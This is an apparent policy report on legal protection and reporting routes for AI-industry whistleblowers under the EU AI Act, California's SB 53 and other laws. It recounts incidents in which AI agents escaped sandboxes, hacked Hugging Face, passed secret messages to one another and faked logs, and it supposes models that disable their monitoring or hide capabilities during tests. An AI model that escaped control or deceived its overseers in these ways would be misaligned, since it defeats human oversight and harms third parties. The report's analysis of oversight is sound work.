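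The report may also expose her to a lawsuit. The Defend Trade Secrets Act makes an exception for reports to federal, state and local officials, which does not appear to cover a Commission official in Brussels. Her confidentiality agreement is also a problem, because no EU rule against such agreements applies to her contract. Anonymity makes a lawsuit less likely, but it would not be a defence if the company identified her.

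AIWI suggests that some Americans may gain protection through the SEC, but this requires a separate procedure and evidence that their company misled investors. It advises them to speak to a lawyer before using the tool and offers to connect them with lawyers who work for free.

The EU AI Office may appeal to a Californian engineer because of its powers over her employer. According to the European Commission, the AI Act's rules apply to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. No American agency has a clear power to make a developer reduce a model's catastrophic risks. The engineer may therefore find that the Office is the regulator best able to act on her evidence, but that it cannot protect her.

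### What the Office can do with a report

According to the European Commission, the AI Office can demand information from a provider, evaluate its models, require it to take measures and impose penalties. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) explains that the Office can also make a provider restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw the model or recall it. These powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the providers' duties began to apply.

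If an engineer reports that her company ignored a test in which a model helped with a cyberattack, the Office can ask for the test results and the company's risk assessment. If the answers are inadequate, the Office can run its own tests on the model, and the Act allows it to request access through the company's programming interface or to the source code. If it confirms the problem, it can require the company to add safeguards, and can limit sales if the company doesn't.

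The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. For a start-up with a turnover of €100 million, 3% is only €3 million, so the maximum is €15 million. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 added inspection powers and penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. PPC Land describes these mainly in connection with the AI systems that the Office supervises, such as those on large platforms, so they may not help with a report about an unreleased model.

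Unlike the SEC, the AI Office can address the danger itself, not only what a company says about it. The company is also already bound by specific duties when a report arrives, even if it has never done anything wrong before. The FTC had this advantage with Twitter only because of an earlier settlement.

A provider does not need the Office's approval before it releases a model, though, so the Office must notice a problem and then act. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that restricting a model's sale is one of the Act's strongest tools, but that a provider can say it has fixed the problem or switched to a different model. He thought regulators should make clear what else they could require, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the company has solved its safety problems. That kind of measure would be more useful to an insider worried about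 how her company tests models than a ban on selling one model.

### Who would read the evidence

The AI Office has more than 125 employees in six units, one of them devoted to AI safety. Because they include lawyers, economists, policy specialists and administrative assistants as well as technology specialists, far fewer than 125 could interpret a model's test logs. The unit that evaluates models reportedly has 36 staff. By another count, 40 of the Office's roughly 140 staff work on safety. Both figures could be right if a few people outside the unit, such as advisers or lawyers, also work on safety. The totals for the whole Office probably differ because it has been growing or because some counts include temporary staff.

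With forty people, the AI Office has much more expertise than earlier recipients of disclosures had. Nobody at the SEC in 2021 had the job of judging whether a recommendation algorithm was safe. But the AI Office's staff have to supervise every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU as well as examine tips, and a leading developer may have more people working on the safety of its own models.

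A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts advises the Office and can send it formal alerts about a model's risks. Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, is the Office's lead scientific adviser. These experts could help interpret an insider's evidence, provided the Office can describe it without identifying the insider.

Even supporters of the Act doubt that this is enough. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on it, told Soares that the Office needs more money, technical skill and political support from the Commission to act at once. In an open letter that Uuk (2026) summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, three nonprofits, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check those declarations,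 such as those about evaluation results and computing power use.

An insider can do part of that check. If a company tells the Office that it evaluated a model thoroughly, and an employee reports that managers stopped the evaluation halfway through, the Office knows what to ask for. It would need hundreds of engineers to judge whether a complete but complicated evaluation was good enough, but not to notice that half the results are missing.

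### Enforcement so far

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. More than 30 providers received them, according to an Agence Europe report that Soares cites. The Office asked how companies protected their models, allowed independent testing and monitored models after release. Providers of the most capable models also had to answer questions about their duties on systemic risk.

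The requests reported in October concerned two particular companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, although some reports give the impression that they were the first. Over the summer, OpenAI agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies gave the Office documents voluntarily. It found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. The requests had gone out by 9 October, when the German news agency dpa-AFX reported in *KI-Angriffe* (2026) that the Commission was demanding information from the two companies.

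Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, added to the confusion with a speech in Dublin on 14 October. She said the Office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. These are the subjects of the August requests, and she did not name any company, as Constantin (2026) notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Euronews published its report on the questions to OpenAI and Anthropic the same day.

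In late November, Uuk's newsletter carried a report that the Commission had asked the two companies for more information. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The newsletter's report may describe a new round of questions or give a fuller account of the October ones.

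Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that these could open in December or be delayed until January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). In its first four months with these powers, the Office does not appear to have fined a model provider or ordered one to withdraw a model.

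The Office made a respectable start for a new regulator, sending its first requests within about three weeks and following up when the answers were inadequate. But the companies had already made the best-known incidents public. The Office has not yet had to show, at least in public, how it would respond to a danger it knew about only from an insider.

An incident in May 2026 illustrates why the Office might need insiders. OpenAI models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software to programmers. Soares writes that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit a report the Act required. According to Bot Mutiny, members of the Scientific Panel have also told Virkkunen that many incidents may go unreported. An employee who knew about the May incident could have told the Office through the tool within days, though it is not publicly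 known whether anyone did. Before 2 August, however, the Office could not yet enforce the rules on models, and the directive's protection was still uncertain.

### How many people have used the tool

The Commission does not appear to have published the number of reports it has received through the AI Act tool. The closest comparisons are two older tools for reporting breaches of the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, and the Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest technology companies treat competitors and customers. The Commission opened both on 30 April 2024, according to *EU Whistleblower Tool Boosts AI Act Enforcement*, a page by the training company AI CERTs. Both tools also offer an encrypted mailbox for anonymous follow-up questions and connect insiders with the teams that investigate the companies.

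Those tools would be a useful guide to how the Commission treats insiders, but it does not appear to have published figures for them either. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover under the Digital Services Act and 10% under the Digital Markets Act, but these limits do not show how often a tip leads to a fine. AIWI considers the AI tool's confidentiality commitments stronger than those of the older tools, so insiders may use it differently.

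The SEC and most of Britain's prescribed persons publish yearly figures on the reports they receive, but the AI Office does not. An insider considering a report therefore cannot tell how many others have reached the three people who read them. The Commission could fix this without endangering anyone by publishing a few annual figures, such as the number of reports received, the share within the Office's powers and the share that led to a request for information. If the numbers are very small, it could give ranges.

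### Internal testing and the research exemption

The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. AI insiders are especially likely to see dangers at that stage. Lawyers disagree about how far this exemption extends, which partly determines whether the AI Office can act on insiders' reports.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, takes the narrower view of the Office's powers. He told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity." He also called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes during development.

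The Commission has defended a broader view. An unnamed official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase," but argued that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has customers there. Euronews reported that the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The other argument is that a company could break the law through poor risk assessment inside its own laboratory, even without an escape. The Commission told Soares that providers must assess and reduce systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", which begins with its main training run. According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg's sources described the possible case against OpenAI and Anthropic in similar terms.

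The argument from escape looks weaker on the text of the Act. Placing a model on the market means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, and an agent that breaks into another company's servers is not a product that anyone has supplied. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, so an accidental escape does not fit it well. The comparison with a virus is a good reason for a law to cover escapes, but it does not show that the Act covers them.

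The lifecycle argument is more persuasive if a company sells the model, now or later. If duties began only on the day of release, a provider would be free to do nothing about systemic risk until then, and the requirement to evaluate the model would make little sense. The hardest case is a model that a company uses internally and never releases. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on how the Office's powers apply to unreleased models, because the Act regulates products. A formal investigation of OpenAI or Anthropic could lead to a court ruling, though probably not for years.

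The dispute affects an insider's protection as well as what the Office can do. Koivula and Koch say it is unclear whether the directive covers a report about risks that arise only from a company's internal use of a model. An insider needs only reasonable grounds for her view of the law, even if it turns out to be wrong, and the Commission's public position should help her show that she had them. An employer could reply that lawyers had warned publicly that the Act did not apply. Nobody knows yet which argument a national court would accept.

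| What the insider reports | Can the AI Office act? | Does the directive protect an insider in the EU? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak security around a model already on sale in the EU | Yes | Yes |
| An inadequate risk assessment of a model due for release in the EU | Probably, and certainly after release | Probably, because the directive also covers breaches that are very likely to occur |
| A test agent that escaped and affected a European company | The Commission says yes, but some lawyers disagree | Probably |
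| Dangerous behaviour in a model that the company uses only internally | Unclear | Unclear |

What an insider includes in a report can therefore affect whether the Office sees a matter it can act on. Suppose an engineer finds that an unreleased model disables the software that monitors it. If she describes only the test, the Office may conclude that the matter is research. She can connect the test to a duty that the Office can enforce by adding, if true, that the company plans to release the model in Europe in six weeks, that the same monitoring software protects a model already on sale there, or that managers have left the result out of the risk assessment.

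An insider can also check what the company has promised. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which commits them to reassess risks after serious incidents and to add safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable. Companies use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, so evidence that a company has ignored it gives the Office a reason to ask questions.

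Other EU laws may help where the AI Act does not. The directive covers breaches of the rules on network security and personal data, which apply whether or not a model is on the market. If a test agent has reached real people's records, a European engineer may be able to report that to the national authority as a data protection breach, whatever a court later decides about the AI Act.

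## California's SB 53: reports to the Attorney General

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, gives some AI employees a strong claim against an employer who punishes them for reporting, but the Attorney General, who receives the reports, has limited AI expertise and no duty to act on them. By contrast, a San Francisco engineer who reports to the EU AI Office reaches people who understand AI models but has no protection if her employer fires her for it.

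In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have required annual outside audits and a kill switch for advanced models, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's narrower compromise. The law applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Its strictest requirements apply to "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

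### Two flows of information

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), companies and employees report to different offices. Companies report to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES), which must hear about any critical safety incident within 15 days of its discovery. The statute defines four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, that results in death or injury
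- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour and in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must report it within 24 hours to whichever authority suits the incident, which could be the police and need not be OES. Large developers also send OES a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The EU AI Office's powers are most doubtful over internal use, so California may receive information about unreleased models that the Office cannot demand.

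Employees report to the Attorney General, to a federal authority, or to someone inside the company with authority over them or over the problem. A July 2025 California State Assembly committee analysis shows that an earlier draft of the bill would have sent both employee and company reports to the Attorney General. Under the final law, companies report to the Office of Emergency Services (OES), and the Attorney General does not automatically see those reports. If a safety researcher told the Attorney General that a model had disabled its own monitoring, and the company had already described the same event to OES as minor, someone would have to compare the two accounts to notice the discrepancy. The statute allows but does not require each office to share reports with other state agencies, the Legislature, the Governor and the federal government.

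### Who has protection, and for what

The first tier of protection is California's general whistleblower statute, which covers any employee who reports a suspected breach of law. SB 53 gave those employees much more to report by turning several safety practices into legal duties. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, and must publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. If managers skip a test required by the framework, the company has broken the law, and a payroll employee who finds out has the same right to report it as a safety researcher.

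Employees of every large AI developer can compare the company's conduct with its framework, as employees at Twitter could with the FTC order. But each company writes its own framework, and vague promises are of little use for this comparison.

The second tier of protection is for dangers that break no law, and it belongs only to covered employees, those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report that the company's activities pose "a specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" that results from a catastrophic risk. The proposed federal standard is similar but has no minimum number of victims. California's definition requires a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also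 come about by one of three routes:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, that the model commits without meaningful human oversight
- the model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

The table applies these definitions to invented cases, assuming that the company has broken no law, except in the case of the false statement.

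| What the insider knows | Does SB 53 protect a report? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A model could help someone make a nerve agent and kill 40 people | No | 40 is below the threshold |
| The same attack would also seriously injure 15 others | Yes, for a covered employee | Deaths and serious injuries count together, so the total is 55 |
| An AI agent acting alone could steal $2 million from each of 600 companies over a year | Probably not | The total is $1.2 billion, but no single incident comes close to $1 billion |
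| Criminals could direct a model to carry out a cyberattack that causes $3 billion in damage | No | Humans would direct the attack |
| A medical chatbot could kill hundreds of people with bad advice | Probably not | Bad advice is not one of the three routes |
| The company announced that it had tested a model for help with biological weapons, but it had cancelled the test | Yes, for any employee | The false statement is itself a breach of SB 53, unless the company made it reasonably and in good faith |
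| A contractor discovers any of the above | No | The law covers only employees |

The threshold is less rigid than it appears in the first two rows, because an insider needs only reasonable cause for her belief. Deaths from a hypothetical attack can't be forecast precisely, so an engineer who thinks that an attack might kill anywhere from 10 to 500 people can reasonably describe more than 50 deaths as a foreseeable risk. The Institute for Law & AI, however, expects such a high and uncertain threshold to discourage employees from reporting, and calls it unprecedented in laws that protect reports of danger. An earlier draft of the bill set the threshold at 100 deaths.

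SB 53 makes it simpler to report a false statement like the one in the table, because an AI employee, unlike Haugen's lawyers, does not have to show that the statement would matter to investors. A member of the communications team who drafted the announcement and then learned that the test never took place could report both facts to the Attorney General. Haugen's own evidence would not qualify, because harm to teenagers' mental health is not a catastrophic risk under the law.

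It is unclear how many people are covered employees. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the term probably includes most employees whose work relates to AI safety, but a court could restrict it to the team that handles catastrophic risks. The law's whistleblower provisions define a critical safety incident slightly more broadly than the rest of the law does, and include theft of model weights that causes only financial loss. Cybersecurity staff therefore have a good argument that they qualify, while a product engineer who happens to see an alarming log has a weaker one. The engineer would do better to look for a breach of law in the same facts, because then her job description would not matter.

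The exclusion of contractors is a more serious gap, because AI companies often hire contractors to attack models to find weaknesses or to test them for dangerous abilities. A contractor who works full time for one company for years might persuade a court that she is an employee, but others have no claim. An earlier draft would have protected contractors too (California State Assembly, 2025), but legislators removed them before the final vote. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises the late amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening safeguards. SB 53 also excludes employees whose contracts fall under the law of another state or country, even if their employer is in San Francisco.

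### Reports inside the company

A large frontier developer must give covered employees a way to report anonymously within the company. It must send the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports with its officers and directors, excluding any who are accused in a report. Covered employees who use this process therefore have a right to the kind of answer that Béjar says he never got from Zuckerberg.

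An anonymous report inside a company can still reveal its author. If only 20 people are allowed to use the internal channel and a report describes an experiment that three of them ran, managers can guess who wrote it. The Institute for Law & AI notes that SB 53 does not explicitly forbid managers to investigate who wrote a report. The statute requires the reporting process to be "reasonable" but does not specify who should run it, so a company could assign it to its own lawyers, who owe their loyalty to the company.

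Under SB 53, an employee may use the internal channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but she has a retaliation claim only if she had reasonable cause for that belief. An employee who reports a sincere hunch may therefore have no such claim if the company identifies her and fires her.

### What happens if the company retaliates

A covered employee who loses her job after warning the Attorney General about a model must show in court that her report was a contributing factor in her dismissal. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act sets the same burden of proof.

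An employee who sues over retaliation can also ask the court for a temporary order while the case continues, which could include returning her to work. The judge has to consider whether her treatment would deter colleagues from reporting, and must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. The company cannot suspend the order by appealing. If she wins, the court may make the company pay her lawyers. For someone who understands an unreleased model, a quick return to work may matter more than damages three years later, because she can see whether anyone has fixed the problem.

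The state's penalty for retaliation is small. SB 53 left the maximum at $10,000 per employee for each violation, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI). A company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in that amount about every ten and a half minutes. A large developer that publishes a false safety statement or ignores its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. An employee's lawsuit for lost pay, and perhaps lost equity, is a more credible deterrent to retaliation than the state's penalty.

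SB 53 also prohibits a frontier developer from entering into a contract that would prevent a covered employee from making a protected report. The agreements that OpenAI insiders described to the SEC in 2024 had no exception for regulators, so a developer would probably break this rule just by signing one. The federal bill would only stop a company from enforcing such terms. SB 53 requires developers to tell covered employees about their rights, through either a workplace notice or a yearly written notice.

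SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between the developer and a federal agency, or where federal law overrides it. As in the EU, someone who works on a military project should therefore get legal advice before relying on the law.

### The Attorney General as a recipient

The Attorney General does not appear to have created a form or mailbox for AI insiders. SB 53 allows them to use the whistleblower hotline that his office runs for all industries. Hotline staff refer each call to the appropriate government authority. This works well for unpaid wages, which a California agency handles, but there may be no authority to take a call about a model that might help someone build a biological weapon if the company has broken no law.

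OES does have a secure online portal. According to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page, companies and members of the public can use it to report critical safety incidents, and companies can also use it to submit their risk summaries. The page does not mention employees' reports. An employee could report an incident there as a member of the public, but OES is required to review only developers' reports. SB 53 also does not protect an employee's report to OES if it warns of a danger but not a breach of law.

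Tech Policy Press points out that the "federal authority" to which employees can report may not include a member of Congress, and it is unclear whether the term covers the federal government's AI testing centre. The same article questions whether "Attorney General" means California's or the federal one. The statute strongly suggests it means California's, because it requires the Attorney General to send annual summaries of employees' reports to the California Legislature.

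No employee's report under SB 53 appears to have become public by early December 2026. This is weak evidence that nobody has made one, because the law exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests. The Attorney General's annual summaries, which begin in 2027, will contain only anonymised and combined information, but they should at least show whether people use the law. The EU AI Office has not yet disclosed whether people use its own reporting tool.

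Critics have three main complaints about the Attorney General as a recipient.

The Institute for Law & AI found no requirement for the state to keep an insider's identity secret when she reports outside the company. The Attorney General's annual summaries must not compromise a covered employee's confidentiality, but he may also forward individual reports to the Legislature. When he does, he must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security, but the list omits risks to the employee. An insider who needs secrecy would therefore be wise to leave out her name or report through a lawyer.

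Critics also object that the Attorney General has no duty to acknowledge a report, investigate it or reply. AIWI had pointed to the EU's deadlines as a precedent when it commented on the expert report that preceded SB 53. If a company has broken the law, the Attorney General can sue, and only he can recover the penalties of up to $1 million. If it has not, his mandate is unclear, so the law can fully protect a covered employee whose report reveals no violation that the Attorney General could sue over.

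The remaining complaint is about the Attorney General's expertise in AI. SB 69 would have required the Attorney General to set up a programme to build that expertise in-house, according to CalMatters, but the bill stalled in an Assembly committee in August 2025 (LegiScan, *CA SB69*, 2025). Attorney General Rob Bonta went ahead anyway, and said in February 2026 that his office was "beefing up" its expertise through an AI oversight programme, according to The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). He does not appear to have announced how many engineers the programme employs, which matters because lawyers who specialise in AI may not be able to read a test log.

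In February 2026, an outside watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without following the company's own safety framework (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI said it believed it had complied, and the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Outsiders could only compare published documents, but an employee with the internal risk assessment could have shown the office which side was right. The question would also have been fairly easy for a lawyer, who would need to know what the framework promised and whether the company did it.

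The Institute for Law & AI still considers SB 53 a great improvement, mainly because employees can now report many more safety problems. It sees faithful implementation as the next step and wants the Attorney General and OES to acquire specialised expertise and work closely together. Many of the law's weaknesses could be addressed without new legislation. The Attorney General could open an encrypted mailbox, adopt a confidentiality policy and promise a reply within three months, as the EU AI Office did voluntarily. He and OES could also agree to compare what companies and employees tell them. But the Legislature would have to act to extend the law to contractors, lower the threshold of 50 victims or raise the $10,000 penalty. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi (2026) expects California's choices to influence AI governance well beyond the state.

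### The Hugging Face attack

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 tested SB 53 sooner than its drafters had expected. The company was measuring how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* relays OpenAI's account of what followed. The models ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only link to the outside was a service for fetching software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service, gained wider permissions and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face might store the answers to the test, and broke into its servers with the help of stolen credentials.

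Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had done it. According to Mission Local, an independent investigation later found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents had discovered a message board and left one another secret messages there, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Agents had also faked parts of their activity logs.

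In the state's view, OpenAI did not have to report any of this to California. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" in SB 53. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and nobody appears to have been hurt.

The fourth kind, deception of the developer, is a closer call than most coverage suggested. The law excludes only evaluations designed to make a model deceive its developer. KQED reported that this exclusion expressly covers the sort of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI's was designed to measure hacking. If agents faked their logs to hide from OpenAI, the remaining question is whether the episode demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk, and one could argue that it did. Snow spoke before the investigators published their findings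 about the logs, but OES does not seem to have changed its position since. A spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

Under SB 53, a company's duty to report mostly begins once someone has been harmed, but a covered employee may report a danger. An employee might therefore have had protection for reporting what the company did not have to disclose. If a member of OpenAI's safety team had noticed in June that agents in a hacking test were reaching the internet, she would have had a good argument that the law protected her in reporting it. Agents that can break into other companies' systems without human direction could plausibly do over $1 billion in damage. If OpenAI's published framework promised better containment than the test had, she could also have reported a breach of law. The Attorney General could then have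 started asking questions weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. There is no public sign that anyone made such a report.

The episode changed some positions. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Wiener had told KQED that he still thought the law was strong, and that he had worked hard for a "meaningful and impactful" bill that Newsom would sign. By September he was telling Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident.

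### California v. OpenAI

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under laws much older than SB 53. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the unfair competition law, which forbids unlawful and deceptive business practices, and the law of public nuisance, which lets the state act against conduct that endangers the community.

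The deception claim resembles the states' cases against Meta. According to the complaint, OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure sandboxes. The state alleges that the company instead deliberately removed protections during testing, did not follow its own policies, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. For the nuisance claim, which depends less on what OpenAI said, the state argues that the company's experiments endangered any product that relies on a computer system or an internet connection, and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable".

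The complaint also alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. The number is hard to interpret without a definition of lost control, because it could include both an agent that opened a forbidden web page and the swarm that, according to the state, gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems. Other agents allegedly reached foreign government databases of health information. The state would need details of every incident to tell how many were serious.

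The state says that OpenAI has refused to give it one. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's description of OpenAI's response to subpoenas from Bonta's office: "a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. A spokesperson said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the Attorney General (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The point about other labs is fair, since Anthropic and Meta have disclosed incidents of their own, but it does little to answer the claim that OpenAI misled people about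 its own precautions. The statement also did not directly address the alleged gaps in OpenAI's response to the subpoenas.

The published reports do not fill those gaps either. The independent investigators' agreement with OpenAI limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July, although the company had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well it had investigated the failure. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a policy group, told Mission Local that it remains an open question "what OpenAI knew and when the company knew it".

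The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. It is also seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). If the judge counted each of the 80 losses of control as one violation, the penalty would be only about $200,000 per defendant. It could be far larger if the judge counted every customer OpenAI had misled. Either way, a court order governing how OpenAI tests its models would matter more, and SB 53 does not expressly give the Attorney General a way to get one.

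The case is at an early stage, and no court has ruled on the allegations. Still, it weakens the criticism that the Attorney General has no mandate unless a company breaks the law, and that a report of danger alone might therefore lead to no action. A public nuisance claim does not depend on a breach of any rule about AI. If the courts accept Bonta's argument, the Attorney General will be able to act on a covered employee's warning about a lawful but reckless experiment. If they reject it, he will have to rely mainly on SB 53 and on whatever a company has told the public.

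The lawsuit also shows a weakness in the state's power to demand evidence. Bonta could issue subpoenas, but he said he was still waiting for adequate answers four months after the attack. The European Commission has also found OpenAI's voluntary answers about the incidents insufficient. A regulator that does not know which records exist has to ask broad questions, which a company can answer with blog posts instead of those records.

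No public account of the case suggests that an insider helped the state. The complaint attributes the figure of 80 to OpenAI, and both Hugging Face and OpenAI had announced the attack. But an employee could provide information that the subpoenas reportedly have not produced. She might know, for example, that the security team keeps a register of escapes, what it is called, and which managers received the entry from May. Bonta's office could then demand the register by name, and OpenAI would find it much harder to justify leaving it out. She would not have to be a covered employee, because California's general statute protects any employee who gives a public body information about a suspected breach of law during an investigation. That statute would not protect a contractor with the same knowledge.

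### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois also have laws on frontier developers, which take effect at the start of 2027. New York's RAISE Act gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with California's 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The reports go to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. In September 2025, before the governor signed it, the bill covered events that showed an increased risk of critical harm even if no one had yet been hurt, the San Francisco Public Press reported. A New York insider's protection comes mainly from the state's general whistleblower law, which, unlike California's, includes contractors and covers dangers that break no law. Illinois's SB 315 resembles the other two laws but adds annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's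 *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Insiders there will be able to compare what they have seen with what the company told its auditor. Since 2025, Illinois's general whistleblower statute has also covered reports to government agencies of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety, so employees there may not have to estimate how many people a danger could harm before they report it.

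## AI safety institutes and independent evaluators

Government AI safety institutes employ many people who can read a test log, but they have almost no power over AI companies. California's Attorney General can sue an AI developer but may employ few people with that skill. Independent evaluators, private organisations that assess a company's models or safety practices under an agreement with it, also understand the evidence but see only what the company shows them. An AI engineer may find an institute or evaluator easier to talk to than a regulator, but the law may not protect the engineer for doing so.

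### The British and American institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. Its researchers test advanced models, often before release, for abilities such as helping someone make a biological weapon or hack a network, and they study how well companies' safeguards work. By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year. The EU AI Office has about 40 people working on safety.

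Companies cooperate with the Institute voluntarily. No law obliges them to give it a model, answer its questions or delay a release after a bad test result. *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), a letter from Anthropic to a House of Commons committee, describes the company's work with the Institute as part of a valued partnership with the government. Ministers promised in 2024 to legislate for developers of the most powerful models, but no such law appears to have passed by December 2026.

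The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards but does not regulate companies. CAISI was also called an AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when the Commerce Department renamed it and described it as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and joint research. It also depends on voluntary agreements, and the executive order of June 2026 did not change that. Congress set aside up to $10 million for its predecessor in 2024, far less than the British Institute had.

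Neither institute appears to invite reports from company insiders or publish a procedure for them. An engineer can send an email, but nobody has promised to keep her name secret, reply by a deadline or limit who reads the message. AI safety is a small field, so she may well know someone at the institute and tell them in person, which would leave her with no record that she had reported anything.

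An institute could check some reports quickly if it already has the model. For example, if an engineer says that a model hides its hacking ability whenever it detects a test, the institute's researchers can design a less obvious test and check within days. If the company has not shared the model, they can only ask for it. If the model's existence is secret, the company would know from the request that someone had talked.

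### Telling the UK Institute

In Britain, a worker who makes a disclosure outside her company can get legal protection most easily by reporting to a prescribed person, but the AI Security Institute does not appear to be on the government's list. An AI company's staff also can't use the law's special route for telling a minister by treating the Institute as part of a minister's department, because that route is open only to workers whose employers are appointed by ministers or have members whom ministers appoint.

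Ofcom, which enforces the Online Safety Act, is on the list. Its entry originally covered broadcasting, telecommunications and similar subjects, but the government amends the list from time to time, so someone with evidence about an online platform should check that the current wording covers it. Ofcom would be a strong recipient because it can demand information from platforms and fine them up to 10% of their worldwide revenue. It is less useful for AI, because the Act covers some chatbots, such as those that search the web or let users share content with each other, but not the behaviour of an unreleased model in a company's own tests.

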